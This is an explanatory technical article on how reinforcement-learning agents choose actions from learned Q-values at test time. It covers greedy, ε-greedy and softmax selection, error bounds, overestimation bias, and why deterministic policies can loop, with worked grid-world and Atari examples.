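# Greedy and temperature-based action selection from learned Q-values at test time

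## From a learned value function to a choice of action

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Many agents do this by learning a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward that will follow each available action. The agent then needs a rule for choosing one action from these estimates. After training, the usual rule is the simplest one, taking the action with the highest estimate. The main alternative is to draw an action at random, with higher probabilities for actions with higher estimates. A parameter called the temperature sets how strongly the draw favours those actions.

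### States, rewards and Q-values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the general setting as a loop in which the agent picks an action according to its policy (a rule that maps its current state to an action, or to probabilities over actions) and the environment responds with a new observation. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) uses a five-by-five grid, which is small enough to work through by hand. The state is the square the agent stands on. The agent can move in four directions, and a move into the boundary leaves it where it was. Reaching the goal square gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode (one run of the task). Every other step gives a reward of −0.04. In training, the agent starts in one corner and the goal is an adjacent corner, four moves away.

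Most methods discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action in a state, for a given policy, is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. Q*(s,a) is the Q-value of action a in state s if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

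With γ = 0.9 in the grid, stepping onto the goal from the square beside it is worth 2. One square further back, the move towards the goal is worth −0.04 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.76. Two more squares back, at the start, it is worth 1.35. The bad moves at the start are not much worse, because Q* is the value of taking an action and then acting optimally, so a bad move lowers the value only through the delay it causes. Bumping into a wall wastes one step and is worth −0.04 + 0.9 × 1.35 = 1.17, and stepping away from the edge wastes two and is worth 1.02. The difference in true value between the best and second-best actions is called the action gap, and here it is about 0.175. With γ = 0.99, the three moves at the start are worth 1.82, 1.76 and 1.71, and the gap shrinks to about 0.06.

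The arithmetic above works backwards from the goal using the Bellman equation,

Q*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max_a′ Q*(s′,a′) ],

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Q-learning uses the same equation without knowing the map. The agent keeps a table with one entry per state and action, and after each step it moves the entry for the action it took part of the way towards a target:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ].

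The learning rate α sets how far each update moves an entry toward its target. With α = 0.5, an entry of 0 for the winning move rises to 1 the first time the agent reaches the goal. The next time the agent steps onto the square beside the goal from one square farther away, the target for that step is −0.04 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.86, so the goal's value spreads outward. Errors can spread the same way because each target contains another estimate. With a table, the entries eventually converge to Q* as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

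A table of Q-values is practical for 25 squares but not for a video game, where almost every screen is new. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), and trained it on seven Atari games. The network takes in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs a Q-value for each legal action (4 to 18, depending on the game) in a single pass. Training moves the Q-value of the action taken towards the Q-learning target by gradient descent on their squared difference. Consecutive frames are too alike to make good training batches, so the agent stores its experience and trains on random samples from the latest million frames. Later versions compute the target with a delayed copy of the network. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) explains that without the copy, the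 target shifts at every update because it depends on the network being trained.

The convergence guarantee for a table of Q-values does not apply to a network. Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in their runs but acknowledged that they had no theory to rule it out. Bista describes a classic small counterexample in which the estimates diverge from the correct values even with a linear function in place of the network. A trained DQN's outputs are estimates with no guarantee of accuracy on any particular screen, though in 2013 they were good enough to average 168 points at Breakout, against an expert human's 31.

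### Three rules for choosing

Greedy selection always takes the action with the highest learned Q-value, the argmax. ε-greedy selection takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Softmax selection, also called Boltzmann selection, chooses action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ),

where τ > 0 is the temperature. Near zero the rule is greedy, and at very large τ it is uniform. Some of the literature uses the inverse temperature β = 1/τ instead, a convention that *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions* (2015) spells out, so a "high β" there means nearly greedy behaviour.

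Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values 1.00, 0.98 and 0.50. The rules then give these probabilities. The last column is the average Q-value of the chosen action.

| Rule | Q = 1.00 | Q = 0.98 | Q = 0.50 | Average Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.05 | 96.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.991 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.01 | 88.1% | 11.9% | about 0% | 0.998 |
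| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 54.8% | 44.9% | 0.4% | 0.989 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 38.7% | 37.9% | 23.4% | 0.875 |

At τ = 0.1, softmax takes the top two actions at similar rates and almost never takes the bad one, but at τ = 1 it takes the bad one almost a quarter of the time. ε-greedy selection with ε = 0.05 loses about as much value on average as softmax at τ = 0.1, but it takes the second-best action exactly as often as the worst. artint.info's *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, part of an online textbook, gives this equal treatment as the main reason to prefer softmax when a few actions look good and the rest do not.

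Under softmax, the probability of the lower-valued of two actions is exp(−d/τ) times that of the higher-valued one, where d is the difference between their Q-values and τ is the temperature. At τ = 0.01, the 0.02 difference between the top two actions makes the second about 14% as likely to be chosen as the first. Because the ratio depends only on the difference, adding the same constant to every Q-value doesn't change the probabilities.

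The formula also does not account for how certain the agent is of each value. An action it has tried ten thousand times and one it has tried twice get the same probability if their estimates are equal, a limitation that artint.info notes for both ε-greedy and softmax selection. A near-even split between two actions therefore shows that their estimates are close, but does not measure the agent's uncertainty about them.

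### Randomness in training and randomness at test time

Textbooks usually introduce ε-greedy and softmax selection as ways to explore. An agent that always exploits its current estimates keeps repeating one action in a state and may never try a better one, so agents act partly at random during training to gather data. Mnih and colleagues started with ε = 1 (entirely random play), lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames, and kept it there. They accepted worse actions during training to get better estimates later.

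A softmax can also be used in the learning target, where it replaces the max over next actions with a weighted average, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019). This changes the Q-values the agent learns, regardless of how it later uses them to choose actions. Some methods instead learn "soft" Q-values, which add to the expected reward a bonus for the randomness of future behaviour. Soft Q-values differ from ordinary ones, but *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) proves that, for optimal values, they preserve every strict ranking of actions when the temperature is small enough.

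Choosing actions at test time is a separate decision from choosing them during training. The Q-values are now fixed and the agent only has to act well, so any reason to use a temperature must be something other than exploration for future training. *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (2023), for instance, lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 during training in its Pong experiments and set it to exactly 0 in the tests. Software libraries also separate the two decisions. In the documentation of the DQN agent from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, ε and the Boltzmann temperature are both settings for data collection. The agent has a separate policy for evaluation and deployment, according to a tutorial for the same software, notebook.community's *1 dqn tutorial*.

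Evaluation practice varies. Bista describes evaluation as usually greedy or with a small ε, depending on the benchmark, and lists testing with the training ε left on as a common bug, because it makes a good policy look bad. The original DQN scores come from play with ε = 0.05, a figure Mnih and colleagues took from earlier Atari work. They saw an advantage in occasional random moves, which force the player to cope with whatever situation follows. A rival method had produced deterministic players that got the same score every time, in some cases by finding one successful sequence of states. This argument supports random moves as a way to make the test fairer, but it does not show that they improve play.

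### The units of a temperature

Q-values are measured in units of reward, so τ is too. Multiplying every reward in a task by ten changes the three Q-values in the table to 10, 9.8 and 5. Greedy and ε-greedy selection do not change, but softmax at τ = 0.1 now gives the probabilities that the table lists for τ = 0.01. A published temperature therefore means little without the reward scale, which is easy to miss. Mnih and colleagues set all positive rewards to 1 and all negative ones to −1 during training, so their network's Q-values are not in game points. The TensorFlow agent has a setting that multiplies the reward, and doubling it has the same effect on a softmax rule as halving the temperature, assuming the network learns the rescaled values equally well.

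The discount factor also affects softmax selection. At the start square of the grid, with τ = 0.1, the agent moves towards the goal 72% of the time if γ = 0.9 but only 41% of the time if γ = 0.99. The best route is the same in both cases, but the agent takes it less often at γ = 0.99 because the Q-values are closer together.

Temperature has a different meaning for Q-values than for the outputs of a language model. A policy network outputs scores called logits, and training adjusts them so that their softmax gives good action probabilities. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) applies a temperature to scores of this sort in a translation model, where values above 1 make the sampled outputs more diverse and values below 1 make them less so. For such scores, τ = 1 gives the distribution that the network represents. Standard DQN training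 never puts the Q-values through a softmax, so τ = 1 has no special meaning for them and may be nearly greedy in one game and nearly uniform in another. The two kinds of output are easy to confuse because the TensorFlow documentation also calls the outputs of a Q-network "logits".

### Why greedy selection is the default

If the Q-values are exactly Q* and the agent observes the full state, greedy selection is optimal. When the agent will act optimally from the next step on, choosing the current action at random earns the average Σ_a π(a|s) Q*(s,a). An average cannot exceed its largest member, so no rule beats taking the maximum. If the agent randomises at many steps, replacing the last random choice with the greedy one cannot lower the expected total reward, and the same is then true of each earlier choice, back to the start. The conclusion also holds in a task that never ends, because discounting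 makes the distant steps count for almost nothing. Greedy selection accounts for long-term reward because Q* already includes the expected reward from all later steps.

Randomising among actions lowers the expected return at every step unless their values are exactly tied. If the values in the table are exact, a softmax draw at τ = 0.1 loses about 0.011 on average compared with the greedy choice, and a draw at τ = 1 loses 0.125, and these losses add up over a long episode.

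Both conditions are hard to meet. Murphy distinguishes problems in which the observation reveals the environment's state (Markov decision processes, or MDPs) from those in which it does not (partially observable MDPs, or POMDPs), and the argument above covers only MDPs. It does not cover Atari games if the agent sees one screen at a time, because many different game states look identical. Mnih and colleagues formally restored full observation by treating the entire history of screens and actions as the state, but they gave their network only four frames of that history.

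The assumption of exact values fails even more often, because a trained network always has some value error, the difference between the learned Q-value and the true one. Let δ be the largest such error over all states and actions. In the three-action example, a δ of 0.011 can make the second-best action look best, if the network rates the best action too low by that amount and the second-best too high by the same amount. A greedy agent would then take the wrong action on every visit to that state, and would lose 0.02 in expected return each time if it acted optimally afterwards. But it would use the same flawed estimates to choose at the next state, and the optimality argument doesn't cover an agent whose values are slightly wrong everywhere.

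## Theory: how taking the maximum turns value errors into wrong actions

A greedy agent with slightly wrong values can lose only a limited amount. The limit depends on the largest value error δ and the discount factor γ.

### The most that greedy selection can lose

Write Q̂ for the learned values. Let a* be the truly best action in a state s, and let b be the action the agent takes because its learned value is highest. Then Q̂(s,b) is at least as large as Q̂(s,a*), and since every estimate lies within δ of the truth,

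Q*(s,b) ≥ Q̂(s,b) − δ ≥ Q̂(s,a*) − δ ≥ Q*(s,a*) − 2δ.

So the greedy action is at most 2δ worse than the best one. The gap reaches 2δ only if the network underestimates the best action's value and overestimates the greedy action's value, each by the full δ.

This counts only one choice. To count the later ones as well, let ℓ(s) be the one-step loss Q*(s,a*) − Q*(s,b). An agent that makes one greedy choice in state s₀ and then plays perfectly loses ℓ(s₀). If it makes one more greedy choice before playing perfectly, it also loses γℓ(s₁), where s₁ is the state it has reached. Carrying on like this gives

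total loss = E[ ℓ(s₀) + γℓ(s₁) + γ²ℓ(s₂) + … ],

an identity that Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, prove in a general form. No ℓ in the sum can exceed 2δ, and 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1−γ), so the total loss is at most 2δ/(1−γ).

The limit is 20δ when γ = 0.9 and 200δ when γ = 0.99. In the three-action example, a δ of 0.011 could swap the top two actions. At γ = 0.99, the same δ allows a total loss of up to 2.2, more than twice the value of the best action.

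Singh and Yee (1994) proved the bound for Q-values in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*. Their proof considers the state from which the greedy agent's total loss L is largest. The agent loses at most 2δ on its choice there and at most L from the next state on, discounted by γ. Hence L ≤ 2δ + γL, which gives L ≤ 2δ/(1−γ). They built on a slightly looser result that Bertsekas published in 1987 for state values, which rate states instead of actions. For state values the limit is 2γδ/(1−γ), because an agent that knows the immediate rewards can be wrong only about the discounted future. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a 1% error in the value function leading to a 198% error in policy value, which corresponds to γ = 0.99, and calls the bound "pessimistic but finite".

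Singh and Yee offered the result as reassurance when researchers were starting to replace tables with approximate functions and it was unclear whether small errors could have arbitrarily bad effects. The result is less reassuring as γ approaches 1. It is also hard to apply, because computing δ requires knowing Q*. The largest mismatch κ between the two sides of the Bellman equation can be computed instead, but it implies only that δ ≤ κ/(1−γ). The limit then becomes 2κ/(1−γ)², or 20,000κ at γ = 0.99, which is too loose to be much use.

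Some tasks reach the 2δ/(1−γ) limit. For example, a single state might have two actions that both lead back to it, where the first gives a reward of 0.02 per step and the second gives none. At γ = 0.99, taking the first action forever is worth 0.02/0.01 = 2, so its Q* is 2 and the second action's Q* is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. If the network rates the first too low by 0.01 and the second too high by 0.01, both come out at 1.99. An agent that breaks the tie the wrong way takes the second action forever and gets a return of 0 instead of 2. Value errors of about half a percent therefore lose the agent its whole return, and this loss of 2 equals 2δ/(1−γ) with δ = 0.01.

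A task reaches this limit only if the errors have opposite signs and maximum size, the gap between the actions is just small enough for those errors to close it, and all of this holds in every state the agent visits. Most tasks will fall well short of it.

### When the error changes nothing

Suppose instead that the action gap in a state is larger than 2δ. The best action's learned value is at least Q*(s,a*) − δ. Every other action's true value is more than 2δ below Q*(s,a*), so its learned value is below Q*(s,a*) − δ. The greedy choice is therefore optimal, even when δ is large. If this holds in every state, the agent plays perfectly and the value errors can't be detected from its score.

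At the start square of the five-by-five grid, the gap is about 0.175 at γ = 0.9, so greedy selection still picks the best action as long as no value error exceeds 0.087. At γ = 0.99, the gap is about 0.058 and the largest tolerable error is 0.029. In this task, a longer horizon therefore both reduces the error that greedy selection can tolerate and raises the upper bound on the loss from 20δ to 200δ.

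The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because greedy selection only compares actions. If the network rates every action in a state 5 points too high, δ is at least 5, but greedy selection still picks the best action. It picks a wrong action only if the error on that action exceeds the error on the best action by more than the difference in their true values. Wang and colleagues make this central to their explanation of why greedy policies often perform well while the Q-function is still inaccurate, and they credit Farahmand with observing that a large action gap protects the choice.

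The economics survey presents the Singh and Yee bound under the heading of error amplification. That description fits greedy selection in states where the gap between the best action's value and the others is small or the errors are large. In other states, greedy selection still picks the best action, so the errors don't affect the choice.

### How often noise picks the wrong action

Estimating how likely a wrong choice is requires a model of the errors, not just a worst-case δ. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) treats each learned value as the true value plus zero-mean noise, so the agent errs when the noise on a worse action exceeds the noise on the best one by more than the gap between their true values.

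Suppose the Q-value estimates for two actions have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The difference between the estimates then has standard deviation 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.141. If the gap between the true values is 0.1, or 0.71 standard deviations, the greedy agent picks the worse action 24% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps. Its last column multiplies the chance of a wrong choice by the gap, which gives the average loss if the agent plays perfectly afterwards.

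| Action gap | Chance of a wrong choice | Average one-step loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 44% | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 24% | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.005 |

Wrong choices are most common when the gap between the actions' values is small, which is also when each one loses the least. The average loss peaks at a gap of about 0.11, roughly the size of the noise on a single action's value.

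More actions mean more chances for a large positive error. If 17 actions are all 0.1 worse than the best one, for a total of 18, and the noise is the same, the chance of a wrong choice rises from 24% to about 76%. The full Atari action set also has 18 actions, although in most game situations the alternatives would not all be this close.

These percentages apply across the states of a task or across repeated training runs, not across repeated visits to one state. A trained network is fixed, so its error in a given state is the same on every visit. A 24% chance of a wrong choice therefore means that the agent always chooses wrongly in about a quarter of such states and correctly in the rest.

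Some tasks have no action gap. If the action is a steering angle, there is always another angle almost as good as the best one. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm*, give a simple example of how unstable the greedy action can then be. The action a is any number from −1 to 1, and the learned value is 1 + εa, where ε here is a small positive coefficient. The greedy action is 1. If the value changes to 1 − εa, the greedy action jumps to −1, however small ε is. They also point out that gaps shrink in proportion to the time between decisions, since an action that lasts half as long makes about half the difference. An agent that acts more often therefore needs more accurate values to rank its actions.

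Even when small errors change which action is chosen, the loss in true value can be small. Wang and colleagues replace the gap with the rate at which true value falls as the action moves away from the best one. Suppose the value falls by at least g·d² at distance d, and the errors on two actions a distance d apart differ by at most Λd. Greedy selection can pick the action at distance d only if the difference in errors is at least as large as the fall in value, so g·d² ≤ Λd and d ≤ Λ/g. The loss is then at most Λd, which is at most Λ²/g. Halving Λ cuts this bound to a quarter, and if Λ shrinks like 1/√n with n samples, the bound shrinks like 1/n.

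The gain depends on errors that vary smoothly from one action to the next. If errors can jump between neighbouring actions, the guaranteed rate returns to 1/√n. The rate also slows if the agent spends too much time in states where the value is nearly flat around its peak. Wang and colleagues prove matching lower bounds, so no analysis can improve on these rates without further assumptions, except by a logarithmic factor in one borderline case. Their examples are inventory control and service allocation, where smoothness is easier to justify than in a video game with unrelated actions.

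### Swaps that cost once and swaps that repeat

When two actions have equal true values, the agent loses nothing by swapping them. For example, if the goal in the grid were in the diagonally opposite corner, moving along either edge first would be equally good. Swapping two nearly equal actions, as in the three-action example where the agent loses 0.02 in value, is almost as harmless if it happens only once.

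A mistake of the same size can be far worse if the agent returns to the state where it made it. At the start of the original grid task with γ = 0.9, bumping into the wall is 0.175 worse than moving towards the goal, but errors slightly above 0.087 in opposite directions can make the bump look better. An agent that bumped the wall once and then played well would lose only 0.175. A greedy agent stays on the same square with the same estimates, so it bumps the wall again. This is the simplest case of a loop, a sequence of states that an agent repeats without progress because it makes the same choice at each return. If nothing ends the episode, the agent receives −0.04 per step forever, a discounted total of −0.4, compared with 1.35 for good play. The loss is 1.75, ten times the one-step loss, matching the factor 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, errors of 0.03 are enough to cause the loop, and the loss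 is 5.8.

Singh and Yee warn that discounting can also make a failure look small. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 moves away, and γ = 0.9. The start state then has a value of 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses only that much discounted reward. Value errors of 0.0003 in opposite directions are enough to make the agent stand still. In such a task, a small bound on the discounted loss does not guarantee that the agent ever reaches the goal.

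A single mistake can also compound without being repeated, because it may take the agent to states it rarely visited in training, where the value estimates are worse and another mistake is more likely. Accurate values along the best route are little help once the agent has left it. The identity for the total loss covers this case too, because it adds up the one-step losses in the states the greedy agent actually reaches.

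### Why the winning estimate is too high

Zero-mean noise leaves each action's estimate correct on average, but the highest estimate tends to be too high because a positive error helps an action win the comparison. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If an organisation ranks projects by estimated value and picks the top one, that project will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

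*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the option it selects. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. That second estimate is right on average, and the truly best option is worth at least as much as the selected one.

The excess is largest when all n options are equally good, and it then equals the expected maximum of their errors. For independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, that is about 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The integral in Ben-Haim's notes gives 1.82 for eighteen. If a network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a state offers eighteen equally good actions, the highest Q-value will be about 0.18 too high on average.

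Differences in true value reduce the excess, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrects figures that came from a faulty simulation. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the top estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and is on average 0.54 too high, not 0.22 as first reported. At a spacing of 2, these figures are 92% and 0.21. Correlated errors also reduce the excess, because an error shared by all the options doesn't change their ranking. The outputs of a Q-network share most of their layers, so part of their error is probably common to all actions, and the figures for independent errors would overstate the effect.

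Overestimation does not by itself reduce reward. If 18 actions are equally good, an agent loses nothing by taking any of them, however much the network overestimates its value. Overestimation causes trouble in Q-learning because the training target uses the same maximum, as Thrun and Schwartz (1993) pointed out in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. If the next state has n equally good actions, each target is then too high by γε(n−1)/(n+1) on average. For ε = 0.1 and 18 actions, that is about 0.09γ. The network learns the inflated target, which in turn raises the targets for earlier states.

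Overestimation can change the ranking of actions because its size depends on the state. If it raised every action's value equally, the ranking would stay the same. The bias is zero where the error ranges of the best and second-best actions do not overlap, and largest where all the actions have similar values. Thrun and Schwartz expected it to be large in fine-grained navigation, where many moves lead to equally good places, and small in games with few good moves. An action leading to a state with many similar options can therefore look better than an equally good action leading to a state with one clear option.

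They also calculated how accurate the estimates must be. Along a good path, the value should rise with each step towards the goal, but overestimation can reverse that order. For a path of 60 steps, five actions and a goal reward of 1, they expected Q-learning to fail in unfavourable cases if the error ε exceeded about 0.0094. In their simulated robot task, learning with their best approximator failed completely at γ = 0.98. One of the less successful networks often overestimated its targets by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. The experiments were small and used 1993 methods, but the mechanism does not depend on the network's size.

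In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) separates the positive and negative errors during learning and proves a convergence guarantee for each. The guaranteed rate can be slower for positive errors. This does not prove that positive errors converge more slowly, but Lee presents it as indirect evidence of the asymmetry, together with constructed examples in which the asymmetry appears.

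Chen and colleagues describe how values can become inflated without random noise. When an action earns a reward, training raises its value in that state and in similar ones, including the next state. The maximum in the target is then likely to pick the same action again, which raises its value further. In the Atari game Alien, they found that the best-rated action in the next state was unusually often the action just taken. If the action's value kept serving as its own next-state value, it would approach r/(1−γ), which is 100 for a reward of 1 at γ = 0.99, even if the action pays off only once. This error favours one action over the others, so it can directly change the greedy choice.

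### Why greedy selection favours rarely tried actions

Taking the maximum tends to select actions with large positive errors, which are most common where data are scarce. Suppose each action's returns have a standard deviation of 1 and the agent estimates the action's value by averaging them. The standard error of the estimate is 0.01 after 10,000 tries and 0.2 after 25. If the action tried 10,000 times is truly worth 1.0 and the one tried 25 times is worth 0.9, the greedy agent picks the worse action 31% of the time. It would almost never make this mistake if it had tried both actions 10,000 times.

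Adding more neglected actions makes the problem much worse. With 17 of them, each worth 0.9 and tried 25 times, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one has a higher estimate than the good action, so the agent almost always takes a neglected action even though it has good information about the better one. The highest estimate among the 17 averages about 1.26.

During training this error tends to correct itself, because the agent tries the overrated action and sees what it earns. At test time the values are fixed, so the error remains. An agent trained on a fixed log of someone else's decisions has the same problem, because it cannot try the action itself. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, notes that such logs cover the actions less well as the number of actions grows, so a reward model has to extrapolate to actions that the log rarely or never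 contains in a given situation.

A neural network does not average returns separately for each action, and its estimates for unfamiliar actions may be too low instead of too high. Greedy selection then passes over those actions, which does no harm unless one of them was the best. The arithmetic above applies when some estimates are too high and others too low. The agent then favours overestimated actions and passes over most of the underestimated ones, so its behaviour can be much worse than the typical error would suggest.

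The usual measures of accuracy can look good even when the greedy agent chooses wrong actions. Suppose an action makes up one in a thousand of the samples, the network overestimates its value by 1.0, and every other estimate is perfect. The average absolute error is only 0.001, but the greedy agent takes that action in every state where its true value is less than 1.0 below the best. Yao and colleagues make the same point about their own error bound, noting that a small average error can hide a large overestimate for a rarely sampled action, which greedy improvement may then select.

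They also work out how much good coverage helps when states and actions are continuous and the values are approximated linearly. For a state described by four numbers and an action described by one, with data spread over the whole range of actions, the part of their bound that comes from wrong greedy choices shrinks only as the sixth root of the average error. Halving that part requires an average error 64 times smaller. Thinner coverage at the edges of the action range makes the rate slower still. This is an upper bound, and actual losses may fall much faster, but it shows that a low average error guarantees little about the action with the highest estimated value.

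Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation and choose the option with the highest adjusted value. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, apply the same idea to an action's advantage, the amount by which it beats the current policy's average. They multiply the estimated advantage by v²/(v² + σ²), where v is the standard deviation of true advantages expected in advance and σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. With v = 0.1, a well-tested action with an estimated advantage of 0.1 and σ = 0.01 has an adjusted advantage of 0.099. A poorly tested action with an estimated advantage of 0.3 and σ = 0.2 falls to 0.06, so it now ranks second. Oren and colleagues used the adjusted values to update policies during training, and aggregate results improved across several algorithms, including ones for Go and chess.

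For a single decision, taking the maximum is still the right rule once the estimates include this correction. If each estimate is the action's expected value given everything the agent knows, the earlier argument against randomising still applies. Ben-Haim's practical objection is that someone has to supply the probabilities. A standard DQN outputs one number per action and no σ, so the agent cannot distinguish a well-tested 1.0 from a 1.26 that is high by chance.

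## Theory: why fixed choices loop and when a random policy does better

Greedy selection from a trained network is a memoryless policy, meaning that it depends only on the current observation. It is also deterministic, because the same observation always gives the same argmax.

Suppose the environment is also deterministic, so that the state and action together determine the next state. The next state then depends only on the current one, s_{t+1} = F(s_t). If the agent is in the same state at step 12 as at step 7, it will be in the same state at step 13 as at step 8, and so on, repeating the same five moves until something else ends the episode. The five-by-five grid has 24 squares besides the goal, so a greedy agent that has not reached the goal after 24 moves has visited some square twice and will never reach it.

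A greedy agent can get stuck in a loop even though video games rarely repeat a screen exactly. A running clock changes the pixels at every step, but the agent keeps making the same moves if the argmax stays the same. Randomness in the environment breaks the loop only if it takes the agent to a state where the greedy action is different. For example, randomly wandering enemies don't help an agent that is pushing against a locked door if its greedy action is still to push.

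*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021) describes such loops in mazes that the agent never saw in training. The agent sees the whole maze from above, so it has all the information it needs, and it has learned to take the shortest path in every training maze. In a new maze, it may misjudge a turn and run into a wall or double back, and then repeat the mistake for the rest of the episode.

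An agent with exact values cannot get stuck in a loop if the only reward is at the goal. The value of its best action rises by a factor of 1/γ with each step towards the goal, which cannot happen at every step of a path that returns to its starting state. The learned values on a loop must therefore violate the Bellman equation somewhere, but the violation can be tiny. Let v_i be the learned value of the best action in the loop's i-th state. Summing the mismatches v_i − γv_{i+1} around a loop without rewards shows that their average is (1−γ) times the average learned value. If the network values every state on the loop at about 1 and γ = 0.99, an average mismatch of 0.01 per step is enough to keep the agent there forever, and it would add very little to the training loss.

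### How long noise takes to break a loop

In an environment with two states, A and B, the only move from A leads to B. From B, the agent can exit, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or go back to A, which gives no reward. With γ = 0.9999, exiting is worth 1 and going back is worth γ² = 0.9998, because the agent can still exit two steps later. If the network estimates the value of going back as 1.02 and gets the other values right, the greedy agent moves between A and B forever. An error of about 0.02 in one Q-value reduces its return from 1 to 0.

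Softmax selection at τ = 0.01 takes the exit with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, on each visit to B. The draws are independent, so escaping takes 1/0.12, or about 8, visits on average. Half of all runs escape by the sixth visit, and about one in ten needs more than 18.

The escape time depends heavily on how far the wrong action's learned value exceeds the right action's. If the gap is d, the expected number of visits needed to escape is 1 + exp(d/τ). For d = 0.1, that is about 22,000 visits at a temperature of τ = 0.01 and 3.7 at τ = 0.1.

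ε-greedy selection ignores the size of the difference. If B has four actions and only one of them leads out, each visit offers an escape with probability ε/4. At ε = 0.05 the agent needs 80 visits on average, and at ε = 0.001 it needs 4,000. If the task stops every episode after 1,000 steps, which allows 500 visits to B, the agent gets out almost every time at ε = 0.05 but only 12% of the time at ε = 0.001. Softmax at τ = 0.01 is quicker than ε = 0.05 when the network narrowly prefers the wrong action, and slower once that preference exceeds about 0.044.

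In all these cases, one right action was enough to escape. Escape is much harder if it takes five right actions in a row, the network prefers a wrong action by 0.02 at each step, and any wrong action returns the agent to the start of the trap. The chance of escaping on one attempt is then the chance of a right action at a single step, raised to the fifth power. Softmax at τ = 0.01 needs about 41,500 attempts on average. With four actions, ε-greedy selection at ε = 0.05 needs 80⁵, or about 3.3 billion, while a uniformly random agent needs only 4⁵ = 1,024. In this trap, adding a little noise to a wrong greedy choice is therefore far worse than ignoring the Q-values. A higher temperature would shorten the escape but cause more mistakes in states where the network ranks the actions correctly.

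### States that look alike

Loops also arise when two states that need different actions give the agent the same observation. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) contains what is probably the smallest example, with two states and two actions, A and B. In one state, A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while B gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, A and B are swapped. The agent cannot tell the states apart, so a memoryless deterministic policy must always choose the same action. At best it receives R once, moves to the state where that action is wrong, and receives −R at every step from then on.

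A policy that picks A or B with equal probability averages zero reward per step. An agent that remembers only its last action does much better by alternating between A and B. The discounted totals below use R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Total discounted reward |
| --- | --- |
| Sees the true state | 10 |
| Alternates A and B, starting with the wrong one | 8 |
| Flips a fair coin at each step | 0 |
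| Always takes the same action, starting with the right one | −8 |

Every difference in the table grows without limit as R increases. Singh and colleagues concluded that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss, and that the best random memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one. So the common hope that an agent's performance would decline gradually as its sensors hid more of the state was unfounded. Their example also limits the case for randomness, because the coin-flip policy is as far below the informed agent as it is above the worst outcome.

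They also worked out what Q-learning converges to in such tasks if the agent explores with a fixed random policy. It averages the reward and the next value over the hidden states, weighted by how often exploration visits each one. If the agent explores the two-state task by flipping a fair coin, both actions average 0, so both learned values are 0. Softmax selection then chooses each action with probability 1/2 at any temperature, which is the best a memoryless policy can do. Argmax with a fixed tie-break always chooses the same action and keeps receiving −R.

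The tie depends on symmetric exploration. Suppose the agent takes A 90% of the time during training. It then spends 90% of its time in the state where A is wrong, so A averages −0.8R and B averages +0.8R. The learned Q-value for B is therefore 1.6R higher, and a greedy agent takes B forever and earns −R. Softmax at a low temperature does almost the same. The training data were accurate, but the Q-values average over a mixture of states that changes once the agent behaves differently.

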